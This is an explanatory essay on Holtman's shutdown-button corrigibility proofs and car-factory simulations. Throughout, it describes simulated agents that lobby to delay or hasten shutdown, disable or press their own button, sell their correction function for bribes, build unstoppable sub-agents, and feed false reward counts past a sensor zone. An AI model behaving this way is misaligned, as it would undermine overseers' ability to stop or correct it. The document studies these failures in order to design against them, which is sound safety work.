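Holtman says his agent meets six conditions, and he wrote two of them, conditions 1 and 5, as equations and proved them. The proofs show that after the button is pressed, his agent takes the same action as a simpler agent that has only the shutdown goal R_S, and that before the press it takes the same action as one that has only R'_N, the normal goal plus the penalty g_c. The proofs need three assumptions about the agent and its world, one of which comes close to assuming part of condition 4.

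### Conditions 1 and 5 as equations

Write π(rx) for the action that the agent picks when its core holds the reward function r and the rest of the world is in state x. R is the full three-case reward function, with f_c and g_c in their slots. Holtman proved that for every x:

π(Rx) = π(R_S x), if people have just pressed the button

π(Rx) = π(R_S x), if people pressed the button at an earlier step

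π(Rx) = π(R'_N x), if nobody has pressed the button

The two lines with R_S express condition 1. They need separate proofs because R includes the correction f_c only in the step just after the press. The line with R'_N expresses condition 5.

The equations are exact, so both agents must send identical commands. Two agents with the same goal could still choose differently between equally good actions, so Holtman's agent needs a fixed rule for breaking every tie. If several of the best actions leave its reward function unchanged, it could choose the one with the shortest sequence of commands, using alphabetical order to break any remaining tie.

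The equations' guarantees depend on the goals that the designers supply. The agent will follow a badly written R_S as exactly as a good one. In the car factory, R_S makes the agent build electric cars. A real shutdown would require a different R_S, and the 2015 paper set aside the task of writing one. The equation for condition 5 has a similar limit, because its right-hand side contains R'_N instead of R_N. Suppose the penalty term subtracted 10,000 for every car the agent built. The agent would build nothing, and the equation would still hold, because an agent with R'_N would build nothing either. The equation therefore doesn't show that g_c disturbs normal work only slightly, which is a separate claim.

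None of the equations directly addresses conditions 2 and 3, which concern incentives to press or protect the button, but the equation for condition 5 bears on them indirectly. An agent with R'_N keeps the same goal whether or not people press the button, so it has no reason to influence the press in order to control which goal it has. Holtman's agent picks the same actions as that agent. But this means that if an agent with R'_N would take the button apart for its metal, Holtman's agent would too.

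### The three assumptions

To state assumption C1, Holtman defines a set of safe actions for each state x, called dntu(x), for "do not touch the utility". An action a belongs to the set if, for every reward function r and every next state sy:

p(rx, a, sy) > 0 implies s = r

Assumption C1 is that the agent always picks from this set:

π(rx) is in dntu(x), for every x and for r = R, R'_N and R_S

C1 requires the probability that the reward function changes to be zero, so an agent that can't rule out a stray particle flipping one bit of it does not satisfy C1. The action must also stop anything else in the world that might alter the function. C1 covers agents with R, R'_N or R_S because the equations compare all three.

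Assumption C2 concerns the scores. For any F, r1 and r2 chosen from R, R'_N and R_S, and for all x and y:

F(r1 x, r1 y) = F(r2 x, r2 y)

C2 requires a reward function to give the same score to the same events, whichever of the three functions is in the agent's core. A function that added reward for having R in the core would violate this. Holtman notes that all the functions in his paper satisfy C2.

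Assumption C3 applies the same idea to the physics of the world. For all x, y and a:

p(rx, a, ry) is the same number for r = R, r = R'_N and r = R_S

C3 requires that the same action have the same consequences whichever of the three functions is in the core. A machine that read the agent's memory and ran more slowly when it found R_S there would violate this condition.

### How the proof works

Holtman first shortens the agent's calculation. In general, the agent has to add up the outcomes for every reward function s that its successor might have. Under C1, the action it picks always leaves r in place, so Holtman drops every term in which s differs from r. For an action that might alter the function, the dropped terms could add up to a negative number, which would make the action look better than it is. The argument still works if the agent compares only the actions in dntu(x), and C1 guarantees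 that its best action is one of them.

The proof then starts after the press and works backwards. In a state where people pressed the button some time ago, the agent's calculation contains the value V of the next state, which contains the value of the state after that, and so on. Holtman expands these values until only probabilities, rewards and discount factors remain. From this state on, R gives the same rewards as R_S, and C2 and C3 allow him to replace R with R_S everywhere else in the formula. The result is the expanded calculation of an agent with R_S, so both agents pick the same action. They also expect the same value, which is 100 in the factory that runs forever.

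In the step just after the press, the agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ p(Rx, a, Ry) × [ R_S(Rx, Ry) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x) + γ V(R_S, R_S y) ]

The two terms in the middle are the correction f_c. They depend on the agent's current state x, not on the action a or the next state y. In the factory, they add 200 − 100 = 100 to the total for every action, so they can't change which action is best. Without them, the formula is the same one an agent with R_S would use, which proves condition 1.

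The correction does affect how much the agent expects in total:

V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x) = V(R'_N, R'_N x)

The shutdown value cancels out, leaving the value that an agent with R'_N would expect from the same state, which is 200 in the factory.

Holtman applies this result to the states before the press. He expands the agent's calculation again but stops wherever people have just pressed the button, and there he writes V(R'_N, R'_N x). Before those points, R is the same as R'_N, so after substitution the whole formula is the calculation of an agent with R'_N, which proves condition 5. For example, if the press comes after two steps, the agent expects 20 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.81 × 200 = 200, which is what an agent that built petrol cars forever would expect.

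The proof puts no limits on the world beyond the three assumptions, so it covers worlds far more complex than the car factory, including those in which the agent is very good at lobbying.

### Whether C1 assumes part of condition 4

Condition 4 covers successor agents as well as sub-agents. Under C1, every successor has the same reward function as the agent before it, so it obeys the button for the same reason. C1 thus excludes any world in which the agent turns itself into something that ignores the button. The proofs of conditions 1 and 5 assume that successors obey the button, so they can't be evidence for the part of condition 4 about successors.

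Holtman does not use them as evidence for it. For successors, he relies on the result by Everitt and colleagues that such agents have an incentive to protect their reward functions, and on his own proof about R_S. These arguments show that the agent has an incentive to keep its function, but C1 requires that it always does so, and something else can outweigh the incentive. In one of Holtman's simulations, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. In that world, the agent's own choice violates C1, so the proofs no longer apply.

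C1 also does not cover the other half of condition 4. An agent can leave its own core unchanged and still build a machine that nobody can stop.

Holtman thinks some version of C1 is unavoidable, partly because of the form of the equations. They require two agents to act alike in every possible future, which the agents can't do if something scrambles one agent's reward function. He thinks a proof without C1 would probably have to establish something weaker, such as that the agents' calculations match until one of them loses its reward function. He looked briefly for an existing theory of this kind and found none. In practice, he expects that whether C1 holds will depend partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the society around it.

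### Why the agent protects R_S

It is easy to explain why the agent would keep its normal goal, since it is pursuing that goal. It is less obvious why it would protect R_S, the part of its code that it will use only after the shutdown button is pressed. Before then, it acts like an agent that has no use for R_S, and Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper shows that an agent with the older correction function would sacrifice any amount of shutdown value for a small gain in normal work.

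Holtman's proof compares two actions that are identical except that one alters R_S. The alteration must be material, meaning that the agent would later act differently because of it. Changing the post-press reward for each petrol car from −2 to 0.5 would not be material, because electric cars, at 1 each, would still be the better choice. The proof assumes that there is some chance of a press, that C1 to C3 hold for the agent, and that their counterparts hold for the altered agent.

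Suppose the alteration would make the agent build six electric cars per step after the press instead of ten. Measured by the original R_S, that future is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 instead of 100. The agent scores its successor's future with its present reward function, which includes f_c. The shutdown value that f_c subtracts is V(R_S, R_S x), the value that an agent with the original R_S would achieve, so it remains 100 despite the alteration. The total after a press is therefore 60 + 200 − 100 = 160. If the agent leaves R_S alone, the total is 100 + 200 − 100 = 200, so it has a reason to resist the alteration.

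In the earlier example where a fault destroys the electric line, the total without g_c stays at 0 + 200 − 0 = 200, so the agent has no reason to prevent the fault.

The results of 2015 and 2019 are therefore compatible. Damage to the world lowers both the shutdown value the agent will receive and the shutdown value f_c subtracts, so the loss cancels out, as in Theorem 6, but damage to the code lowers only the value the agent will receive. The 2015 correction function would not have distinguished between the two, because it subtracts the value the agent actually expects under the shutdown goal after its first action. If that action were the alteration, the formula would subtract 60, and the total would be 60 + 200 − 60 = 200. Protecting R_S therefore requires both a model in which the agent's code can change and a correction that refers to what an unaltered agent would have achieved.

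The proof sets no minimum size for the incentive. In the example, the agent loses 40 from the alteration at the time of the press. If the press is six steps away, the discounted loss is 40 × 0.9⁶ = 21.3, and if the chance of a press is only 1%, the expected loss is 0.21. A petrol car is worth 2, so the agent would let someone alter R_S in exchange for one extra car. Holtman therefore has to assume C1 rather than derive it from the incentive.

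### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman added C3 because he could not find a way to finish the proof without it. He then asked whether an agent could make C3 false, and whether it would gain by doing so. He found that it could, and called the result virtual self-sabotage.

The agent builds a device that reads the reward function in the agent's core and slows the electric car line if it finds R_S. The device never actually switches on, because the core holds R both before and after the press, R being the complete function with all three cases. But to calculate f_c, the agent must imagine a world in which its core holds R_S, and in that world the device does switch on. If the device cuts production from ten electric cars per step to one, the imagined shutdown value falls from 100 to 10. The real shutdown value is still 100, so the total after a press is 100 + 200 − 10 = 290.

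The table sets this beside the earlier examples.

| Before the press | Shutdown value the agent will receive | Normal value added by f_c | Shutdown value subtracted by f_c | Total after the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Someone alters R_S | 60 | 200 | 100 | 160 |
| The electric line breaks, with no g_c | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The agent builds the device | 100 | 200 | 10 | 290 |

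The penalty g_c does not prevent this, because it applies only when the imagined shutdown value falls below 5. The agent can avoid the penalty by building a device that slows the line without stopping it.

The agent also becomes less corrigible, because it now gains from the press. It values its whole future at 200 + 90 × 0.9⁶ = 247.8 if the press comes after six steps and at 253.1 if it comes after five. When one act of lobbying brings the press forward by a full step, the agent gains 5.3 and gives up at most 2. Holtman simulated the device at five levels of lobbying power, and at every level the agent built it and lobbied for an earlier press.

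Holtman's first remedy was to make the device impossible to build. After a press, an agent with R and an agent with R_S behave identically, so the device can't distinguish them by their behavior and has to read the core itself. Holtman suggested shielding the core, surrounding it with noise generators and penalizing the agent if anything came near it. He did not find this satisfying, because an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might think it could read the core through the shielding. Expecting the higher total, it would then build a device that could never work.

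The better remedy changes the calculation. In the repaired correction function, f_cT, the imagined agents have R in their cores, just as the real agent does, but they treat it as if it were another function:

f_cT = V^N(R'_N, Rx) − V^S(R_S, Rx)

Here V^N is the value when an agent finds R in its core but acts as if it had found R'_N, and V^S is the value when it acts as if it had found R_S. A device that detects R_S now finds R in both the real and imagined worlds, so it never switches on. The correction subtracts the full 100, and the total returns to 200. A device that detects R instead would switch on in both worlds, and the total would be 10 + 200 − 10 = 200.

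With f_cT, Holtman no longer needs C2 or C3, only a version of C1. It says that the agent with R in its core always preserves R, whether it acts on R itself or treats R as R'_N or R_S. He takes this as a sign that C2 and C3 were mostly products of his notation. The new equations are harder to interpret because they compare the agent with imagined agents that treat R as R'_N or R_S, instead of with ordinary agents that have R'_N or R_S. Holtman writes out the proof for condition 1 but omits the one for condition 5, which he describes as similar to the earlier proof. He proves that the agent with f_c protects R_S, but does not repeat that proof for f_cT.

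### The 2020 proof for repeated changes of goal

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaced the button with an input terminal through which people can change the agent's goal as often as they like. A fixed "container" reward function reads the current "payload" reward function from the terminal. To stop the agent, people upload a payload that makes it switch itself off.

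The state of the world now has three parts, written ipx. The signal i is the current payload, p is the payload from the step before, and x is everything else. When i and p differ, people have just made a change, and the container function adds a correction:

V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx)

V_p is the value of continuing with the old payload forever, and V_i is the value of continuing with the new one. When people switch the factory from petrol to electric cars, the agent receives 200 − 100 = 100, as with f_c. If they later switch back, the correction is 100 − 200 = −100, so the agent gives that amount back. Its total is then 200 − 100 = 100, the same as if it had kept making electric cars. The agent gains nothing from either change.

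A single equation, S1, now covers both condition 1 and condition 5. Under S1, the agent in every state takes the action it would take if the current payload were permanent. The only assumption is that the terminal correctly stores the previous signal. S1 needs nothing like C3, because the correction places both agents in a hypothetical world where the terminal shows its actual signal, much as f_cT keeps R in the core.

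The proof is also more rigorous about infinite sums. In 2019, Holtman allowed a discount factor of 1 and worked with endless formulas without stating when they add up to a finite number. In 2020, he starts with an agent that has no steps left, whose value is zero, and shows that if the result holds for n steps, it holds for n + 1. To extend it to endless runs, he requires a discount factor below 1 and a limit on the size of the rewards. The printed version of this last step seems to contain a slip, because it equates the agent's value just after a change with its value under the new payload, which would be 100 in the switch to electric cars. The argument for n steps gives the value under the old payload, 200, and the proof works with that figure.

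A second theorem, S2, comes closer to conditions 2 and 3 than anything Holtman proved in 2019. It compares two worlds that differ only in who or what controls the future signals from the terminal. For example, people might choose the payload after long debate in one world, while a random number generator picks it in the other. Under S2, the agent takes the same action in both. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the world reacts to the copy of the signal inside the agent's core only through the agent's own actions. Because S2 concerns only this digital signal, an agent can satisfy it and still take the physical terminal apart for spare parts, or lobby for reasons unrelated to the signal.

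Holtman also extended the result to an agent that has to learn how its world works. The agent plans a limited number of steps ahead using a model it learns from experience, and he designed the model so that its predictions always meet the assumptions of both theorems. S2 therefore holds from the moment the agent starts running, even if its predictions are still random. It holds because of how the agent ranks its options, so an untrained agent could satisfy S2 and still smash the terminal by accident.

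These proofs need fewer assumptions partly because the model is simpler. The container function lies outside the modeled world, where nothing can change it, so the model cannot represent the events that C1 was meant to exclude. For an agent that might lose or rewrite its reward function, Holtman refers to the 2019 work.

### The 2021 design without a correction term

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that behaves the same way without any correction. The agent has a model of the real world, called the learning world, and a deliberately altered copy, called the planning world. It works out the best action in the planning world and takes that action in the real world.

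In the planning world, the goal that people have entered at the terminal determines the reward for every future step. The signal at the terminal can still change, but this doesn't affect the agent's rewards or actions. Holtman shows this in diagrams, where arrows connect each thing to whatever it influences. He reroutes the arrows that run from future signals to future rewards so that they start from the present signal.

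His example is an agent that makes paperclips. In one step, it can either make ten paperclips or enter a new goal that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step whatever happens. An agent that planned with an accurate model of the world would enter the new goal, since it would collect that reward from the next step on. In the altered planning world, the new goal never takes effect. Later rewards are the same either way, so the agent compares 10 with 0 and makes the paperclips.

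Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to something in the planning world if replacing that thing's behaviour with any other behaviour would not change the agent's expected utility. An agent is indifferent to the terminal signal if no chain of arrows leads from its actions through the signal to its rewards. Holtman calls this rule almost a tautology, and readers can check it by looking at the diagram.

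He states that this agent behaves exactly like the one from 2020. The new design makes it easier to see what the earlier proofs established. At each step, the agent plans as if its current goal were permanent, takes one action, then checks the terminal and plans again. The design also rules out virtual self-sabotage, because the agent no longer subtracts a shutdown value that it could lower. But like the earlier agents, it ignores anything that only its next goal will need, such as the electric line.

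The 2021 design lacks one result that Holtman proved in 2019. The planning agent does not treat its own reward function as part of the world, so it has no incentive to protect that function. Holtman writes that the agent will be mostly indifferent to what happens to the hardware between the inputs and outputs of its core, and that it might damage this hardware while trying to reach the inputs. He addresses this danger with separate safeguards, such as sensors around the core and a penalty for setting them off. He also says the general problem of stopping an agent's sub-agents in an emergency is still unsolved.

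## What the simulations show

Holtman built a simulator of the car factory while working on the agent model and the proofs, and used each of the three to check the others. He arrived at f_c by trying candidate correction functions in the simulator. The simulator also produced runs in which the corrected agent presses or disables its own button, or sells its correction function.

### A world small enough to search completely

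The simulated world contains the factory, the people's countdown to the button press, and any extra action that a particular run adds. The main lobbying runs last 25 steps, and many of the others stop after about 15. The agent doesn't learn. It predicts the effect of an action by running a copy of the simulated physics, so its predictions are always right, and it picks the course of action with the highest discounted reward. Holtman calls this agent super-intelligent because it is as good at its task as anything in its world could be. The world is so small that a single processor core finishes all the runs in the paper in under two seconds.

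In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published a set of test environments in which agents learn by trial and error, so an agent can fail a test because it learned badly. In the car factory, the reward function favours every unwanted action the agent takes.

The simulations represent people only as a countdown to pressing the button. The countdown starts at 6 and falls by 1 per step, and the button is pressed when it reaches 0. Each act of lobbying raises or lowers the countdown by the agent's lobbying power, which is 0.6 by default.

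Holtman prints each run as a line of symbols, called an action trace. The letter `p` stands for a step spent building ten petrol cars, `e` for ten electric cars and `o` for doing nothing. The arrows `>` and `<` stand for building nine petrol cars while lobbying for a later or an earlier press, and `#` marks the press. This is the trace of an agent that leaves the button alone:

`pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee`

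It builds petrol cars for six steps, people press the button, and it builds electric cars for the other 19. Without a correction function, the agent produces this trace instead:

`p>>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeee`

The agent lobbies in 12 of the first 14 steps, which delays the button press by eight steps. If several courses of action are equally good, the simulator prints a trace for each, so multiple traces for one run mean the agent is indifferent between them.

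### Lobbying with and without f_c

The uncorrected agent lobbied for a later press at all 15 lobbying powers that Holtman tried between 0.1 and 5.0. At a power of zero, where lobbying has no effect, it did not lobby. Even at 0.1, lobbying once helps the agent, because people press only at the end of a step. If the countdown stands at 0.1 after step 6, the agent gets all of step 7.

| Lobbying power | Acts of lobbying without correction | When the press comes |
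|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | after step 7 |
| 0.5 | 11 | after step 12 |
| 1.0 | 19 | after step 25, the last |
| 2.0 | 10 | never |
| 5.0 | 4 | never |

A powerful agent lobbies less often because each act achieves more. At 5.0, four acts keep the button unpressed for the factory's whole life.

With f_c, the agent never lobbied at any of these five powers, and people always pressed the button after step 6. Holtman got the same result in 2020 with the version of the agent that accepts repeated goal changes.

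### The 2015 correction function in the factory

Holtman also put the correction function of Soares and colleagues into the simulator, mainly to see whether the program would reproduce the function's known failures. The 2015 formula uses the normal utility that the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. In the factory, the agent can often predict with certainty that someone will press the button in the next step. The formula then conditions on an event of probability zero, so the expected utility is undefined, as in division by zero. He had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, and the agent lobbied for a later press at all five powers. No other constant would have balanced the two branches either.

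Soares and colleagues had not predicted this failure, which comes from using their formula in a world where the agent can be certain of a press. When Holtman dropped the two conditions about the button from the formula, the agent behaved well at powers of 0.2 and 0.5 but lobbied for an earlier press at 1.0 and above. This version calculates its compensation from one step before the press, so it counts the cars from that step again. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 under the normal goal and −18 under the shutdown goal, and the difference gives the agent a bonus of 36 at the press. Discounting makes this bonus worth more if it comes sooner.

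In a later forum comment, Holtman traced the failure of the 2015 design mainly to this use of conditional probability. He no longer fully supported his earlier view that the failure was partly due to a model in which nothing can change the utility function.

The failure that Soares and colleagues did predict appeared in a simulated version of the coin and the arm. In step 3, the agent can gamble instead of building cars as usual. If it wins, it gets 20 cars. If it loses, it gets none and a small arm presses the button. The arm takes no resources, and Holtman switched lobbying off to keep the results clear.

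| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 function | f_c and g_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | declines | gambles | declines |
| 0.4 | declines | gambles | declines |
| 0.5 | declines | gambles | indifferent |
| 0.6 | declines | gambles | gambles |
| 0.7 | gambles | gambles | gambles |

The uncorrected agent gambles only if its chance of winning is above about 0.69, because losing also ends petrol production three steps early. The agent with the 2015 function gambles at any odds because it receives the same credit whether it wins or loses. The agent with f_c and g_c considers only the odds. Winning brings 40 units of reward and ordinary production brings 20, so it breaks even at a 0.5 chance of winning.

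f_c therefore removes the incentive to gamble at bad odds, but at good odds the agent still builds a device that may shut it down. Holtman counts this as a failure of condition 3 whenever the chance of winning is 0.5 or more. The agent has no wish for the press itself. It takes a good bet, and in this run the bet comes with an arm. He expects that an agent able to gamble without the arm would leave it out if building it took significant resources, but he did not simulate that case.

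### A tenth of a car

In another run, the corrected agent can also press the button or permanently disable it in step 3. Holtman varied how many cars the agent builds while doing either. If these actions would reduce output by 1% or 2%, the agent leaves the button alone. If output would stay the same, the agent is indifferent between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it, so the simulator prints three traces.

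With 1% more output, a gain of a tenth of a petrol car or 0.2 units of reward, the agent always brings about one of two futures. Either petrol production ends after step 3, or nobody can ever stop it. The simulator still prints a trace of each. The agent is indifferent between them because f_c makes them equally valuable to it.

This run shows how much depends on the physical measures that are meant to make touching the button costly.

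### What the agent refuses and what it sells

In the runs on utility preservation, the agent can rewrite part of its reward function in step 3 while still building ten petrol cars. Holtman first let it change the reward for an electric car before the press, normally 1. It was indifferent to new values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which would leave petrol cars as the better choice, and it refused 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. It also refused to raise the reward for a petrol car after the press from −2 to 1.0 or more, although it was indifferent to 0.5. At 1.0, petrol and electric cars would be tied, so its successor might build either. The simulator assumes the worst of the tied choices, so the change appears to reduce utility.

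The agent is less reliable when someone bribes it to delete f_c. In the run with the Bribal Cat, it refused bribes of 0, 2 and 4 cars and accepted every larger one up to 14, the highest Holtman tried. Its successor, which lacked f_c, then lobbied to delay the button press.

A small bribe is enough because of how the rewards work. After taking the bribe, the successor lobbies for seven steps and makes one fewer petrol car at each, a loss of about 9.4 units after discounting. The agent judges this future by its present reward function, which still contains f_c and so gives no weight to when the button is pressed. It therefore counts only the missed cars as a loss. They are worth about as much as 4.7 cars received at once, so the agent refuses a bribe of four cars and accepts one of six.

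Holtman then added the optional penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. This raises the loss to about 10,009.4 units, or 5,004.7 cars. In the runs, the agent refused an offer of 5,004 cars and accepted one of 5,006. The penalty raises the required offer by a fixed amount, so anyone who can offer more can still get the agent to give up the correction function.

The prospect of a bribe can also affect the agent before the Cat appears. When Holtman fixed the bribe at six cars and varied the lobbying power, the agent with f_c still in place lobbied for an earlier press at powers of 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0. At 1.5 and 3.0 it then accepted the bribe. He explains that the agent foresees the bribe and tries to put its successor where the successor's actions will score best under the present reward function.

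### Machinery and sub-agents

Three agents faced a fault that would destroy the electric car line at step 10 unless they used one car's worth of production in step 3 to prevent it. The uncorrected agent prevented the fault but also lobbied. The agent with f_c alone let the fault happen, so after the button press it built electric cars for three steps and then did nothing for the rest of the run. The agent with both f_c and g_c prevented the fault and did not lobby. Holtman repeated the test in 2020 with maintenance that took a whole step of production, and a penalty term had the same effect.

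The agent with f_c also ignores the coming press when it decides what to invest in. In one run, it could give up a step of petrol production to improve the electric line. It refused an improvement from 10 cars per step to 15 or 20 but accepted one to 25, because only at 25 would electric cars earn more than petrol cars before the press. Measured from the start of the run, the improvement to 20 would have lost the agent 16.2 units and returned more than 30 after the press. In another run, the agent spent step 6 building a better petrol line that it never used, because people pressed the button at the end of that step.

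In his 2020 paper, Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness. He compares the agent to a government office that keeps approving grants under a failed policy until the policy ends. He accepts the waste in exchange for an agent that doesn't lobby.

Sub-agents produced a similar pattern. In step 3, the agent could build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. A line that obeyed a stop signal cost the same as one that ignored it.

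| Agent | Second line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | stoppable | yes |
| f_c alone | either | no |
| f_c and g_c | stoppable | no |
| 0.9 × f_c | stoppable | yes, twice |

The stop signal takes one step to arrive. The uncorrected agent sends it just before the button is pressed, so the second line stops in time. The agent with f_c and g_c sends it only after the button is pressed, so the second line makes ten more petrol cars, which the shutdown goal penalises. In these runs the main agent sends the signal, and none includes a sub-agent that responds directly to the button.

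The last agent in the table gets only 90% of the usual compensation, so it loses something at the press. It therefore gives some weight to what happens afterwards, enough to choose the stoppable line without g_c. But it also has a reason to delay the loss, and it lobbied twice, moving the press from step 6 to step 8. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal to subtract slightly less than the full value of the new goal involves a similar compromise.

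### Lobbying when people fight back

In the first version of the factory, people do nothing after pressing the button. Holtman added a response in 2020. If the agent keeps making petrol cars after people change its goal, they conclude after three steps that something is broken and attack the factory, destroying the petrol line but leaving the electric line intact.

The corrected agent never provokes this attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as its goal changes. But at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, it lobbies for a later change of goal. The revised 2019 paper mentions this as "lobbying for other reasons". This lobbying is also a small working example of Yudkowsky's worry about people who resist when the button fails.

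Before people change its goal, the agent acts exactly like an imagined agent that will make petrol cars forever and that people would attack. The imagined agent lobbies to delay the attack and, because of discounting, prefers to lobby as late as possible. At a power of 0.3 it needs only four acts of lobbying, and all of them can wait until after the goal change. By then the real agent has switched to electric cars and has no reason to lobby. At 0.4 the imagined agent needs eight acts, and four of them fall before the change. The real agent copies those four, which delays the change by two steps.

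At powers of 1.0 and above, the real agent no longer lobbies. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful. But the traces suggest, less comfortingly, that the agent stops lobbying because a powerful agent doesn't need to start as early. The imagined agent still lobbies at these powers, and it delays the attack until the end of the run or prevents it altogether. The real agent might lobby again in a world where people had to be stopped early.

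### How far the runs can be trusted

The program searches every option, so its results contain no sampling error. A single act of lobbying in a trace therefore shows that the reward function favours lobbying in that world. A trace without lobbying is weaker evidence, because it covers only one world and the actions the programmer put into it. For example, no early run could have revealed virtual self-sabotage, because none of them offered the agent a suitable device to build.

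A reader of the paper argued that g_c gives the agent a reason to press the button if the agent's lobbying power is large enough. Holtman replied that this incentive would show up as lobbying in the run with the electric car fault, and would also have made his proof impossible. That run used a lobbying power of 0.6, so it can't by itself rule out lobbying at higher powers, but the proof covers those too if its assumptions hold.

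The simulations show only what the reward function favours when the agent understands its world perfectly. They don't test whether anyone could build an agent with this design. A real system would have to learn its model of the world and would make mistakes, and the people around it would do more than the simulated people, who only count down from six.

Bugs are another possible problem, because one person wrote the model, the proofs and the code. Rounding errors in the first version of the simulator delayed the button press by one step in a few traces, and the second version corrected them. Bugs are less of a concern because the program reproduced the gambling failure predicted in 2015, and because readers can check some results by hand, including the size of the bribe. Holtman released the code under an open-source licence and asked for a clean-room re-implementation, in which someone else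 rewrites the simulator and its scenarios without working from his code.

Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the simulations. A reader on LessWrong described an unfinished TypeScript rewrite of the simulator, meant to be easier to read than the original, which is written in the text-processing language Awk. The 2020 runs aren't an independent check because they use the same simulator. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) reports tests in navigation puzzles and on language models that write code, but it tests a different design. In that design, the training signal rewards each action for how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected updates.

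## What rests on argument and engineering

Holtman proves theorems for conditions 1 and 5. He relies mainly on engineering measures for conditions 2 and 3, which forbid any incentive to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. For much of condition 4, which covers sub-agents and successors, he relies on an argument about how capable agents will probably behave.

### Making the button costly to touch

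The correction function f_c makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so a very small advantage can decide whether it presses or disables the button. An advantage of a tenth of a car was enough in the simulations. Holtman therefore wants both actions to always use up resources that could otherwise build cars. He thinks designers can usually arrange this, because a capable agent will treat physical resources as interchangeable.

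He considers a silently disabled button more dangerous than an unwanted press, so his example design focuses on preventing silent disabling. People run a remote operations centre that regularly sends the agent a message permitting it to keep using its normal goal, R_N. The centre signs each message with a private cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have. A process in the agent's core checks the signatures and treats the button as pressed if valid messages stop arriving. To press the button, people tell the centre to stop sending messages.

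The agent can't disable this button by cutting a cable, because the button counts as pressed when valid messages stop arriving. It would have to keep valid messages coming after people had stopped them. It could build a fake centre to send them, but it would need the private key, so it would have to break the encryption or raid the real centre. Either would take a great deal of resources. Holtman expects the agent to leave the checking process alone because it has an incentive to protect its reward function.

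But the same feature makes the button easy to press, because a jammed antenna or a severed cable can trigger shutdown behaviour. The design therefore supports condition 2 better than condition 3. This is probably safer than the reverse, since most tampering would end with the agent shutting down, but an agent that jams the antenna for its own purposes still breaks condition 3.

The agent is deterred from manipulating the button only if it would lose more than it gains. Holtman assumes that the normal goal, R_N, contains no explicit incentive that would lead even an agent with R_N alone to manipulate the button. This is a lot to assume. Soares and colleagues describe the normal goal as potentially flawed, and the button exists so that people can intervene when a flaw shows up, but one of those flaws could be an incentive to manipulate the button.

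An agent can have reason to tamper with the button even if its goal never mentions it. If an outsider offers the agent 20 petrol cars, worth 40 units, to disable the button, the security measures must take more than 40 units to defeat. Holtman accepts that a clever attacker might create such conditions, but he does not examine specific attacks. Locks and encryption also do not protect the people who decide when to press the button. In the 2020 runs where people would attack a disobedient factory, the agent lobbied for its goal to be changed later, without touching the input terminal.

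### The safety zone

Holtman also suggests a penalty in R_N for any object that enters a safety zone around the core and the message receiver. Holtman's 2020 example, for the learning agent with an input terminal, puts the core in its own building, some distance from the factory, with five metres of mostly empty space around it. Long cables, mostly underground, connect the core to the terminal and to the agent's sensors and machines. Sensors on the core's surface monitor the empty space. If something new comes within five metres, an alarm alerts human responders and the agent receives the penalty.

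An agent that earns its reward from a car counter may do better by feeding false counts into its core than by building cars. To prevent this, Holtman would cap the reward at twice the production that people expect, then set the penalty high enough to cancel the most that false counts could earn. In the car factory that runs forever, building cars is worth 200, so false counts would be worth at most 400 under the cap. A penalty of 500 reduces that maximum to −100, so the agent keeps building cars.

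As with the penalty for changing the reward function, setting this one too high would make the agent devote too many resources to protecting its core. It might even endanger people who had no intention of attacking. Soares and colleagues similarly worried that an agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what could waste resources repeatedly checking that it was still able to shut down.

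The safety zone also depends on the agent predicting the penalty correctly. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and drives it into the core building to inject false counts. The agent has no record of how the sensors respond to a polka-dotted robot, so it has to guess from similar cases. If it wrongly predicts that the sensors will miss the robot, the penalty won't deter it. In the story, the break-in also corrupts the core's software, and the factory explodes.

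Holtman suggests a decoy for an agent that can get past the sensors. Designers put a simple button in the factory and surround it with the same kind of sensors. The agent earns a high reward for pressing this button without setting them off, but any press shuts the agent down. An agent that learned to evade the sensors would do best to press the decoy first. This may be a sensible tripwire, but it gives the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Condition 3 forbids such an incentive, and Holtman assumes that R_N doesn't contain one when he argues that the design meets conditions 2 and 3.

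### Successors and second assembly lines

Condition 4 covers several kinds of machine, and Holtman has a different answer for each. For successors, he relies on the agent's incentive to protect its reward function. That incentive was too weak to stop the agent from selling its correction function to the Bribal Cat.

Holtman relies on the penalty g_c for sub-agents that do the agent's main work, such as a second line of petrol cars. This penalty applies when the shutdown value falls below 5.

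However, g_c measures how much damage a sub-agent does under R_S, not whether anyone can stop it, so an unstoppable production line can escape the penalty if it is small enough. In the endless factory, each petrol car that such a line makes per step lowers the shutdown value by 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. A line that makes four cars a step lowers the value from 100 to 20, which is still above the threshold. The penalty would apply only at five cars a step, when the value would fall to 0. With a four-car line, the agent would leave out the stop function if doing so saved it anything.

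Holtman did not simulate smaller lines, but this result follows from his reward functions. A higher threshold would not fully solve the problem, because no threshold can allow a stoppable line that makes ten petrol cars a step and rule out an unstoppable line that makes one. Both leave a shutdown value of 80, since the stop signal takes a step to reach the stoppable line.

### The petrol-engine line

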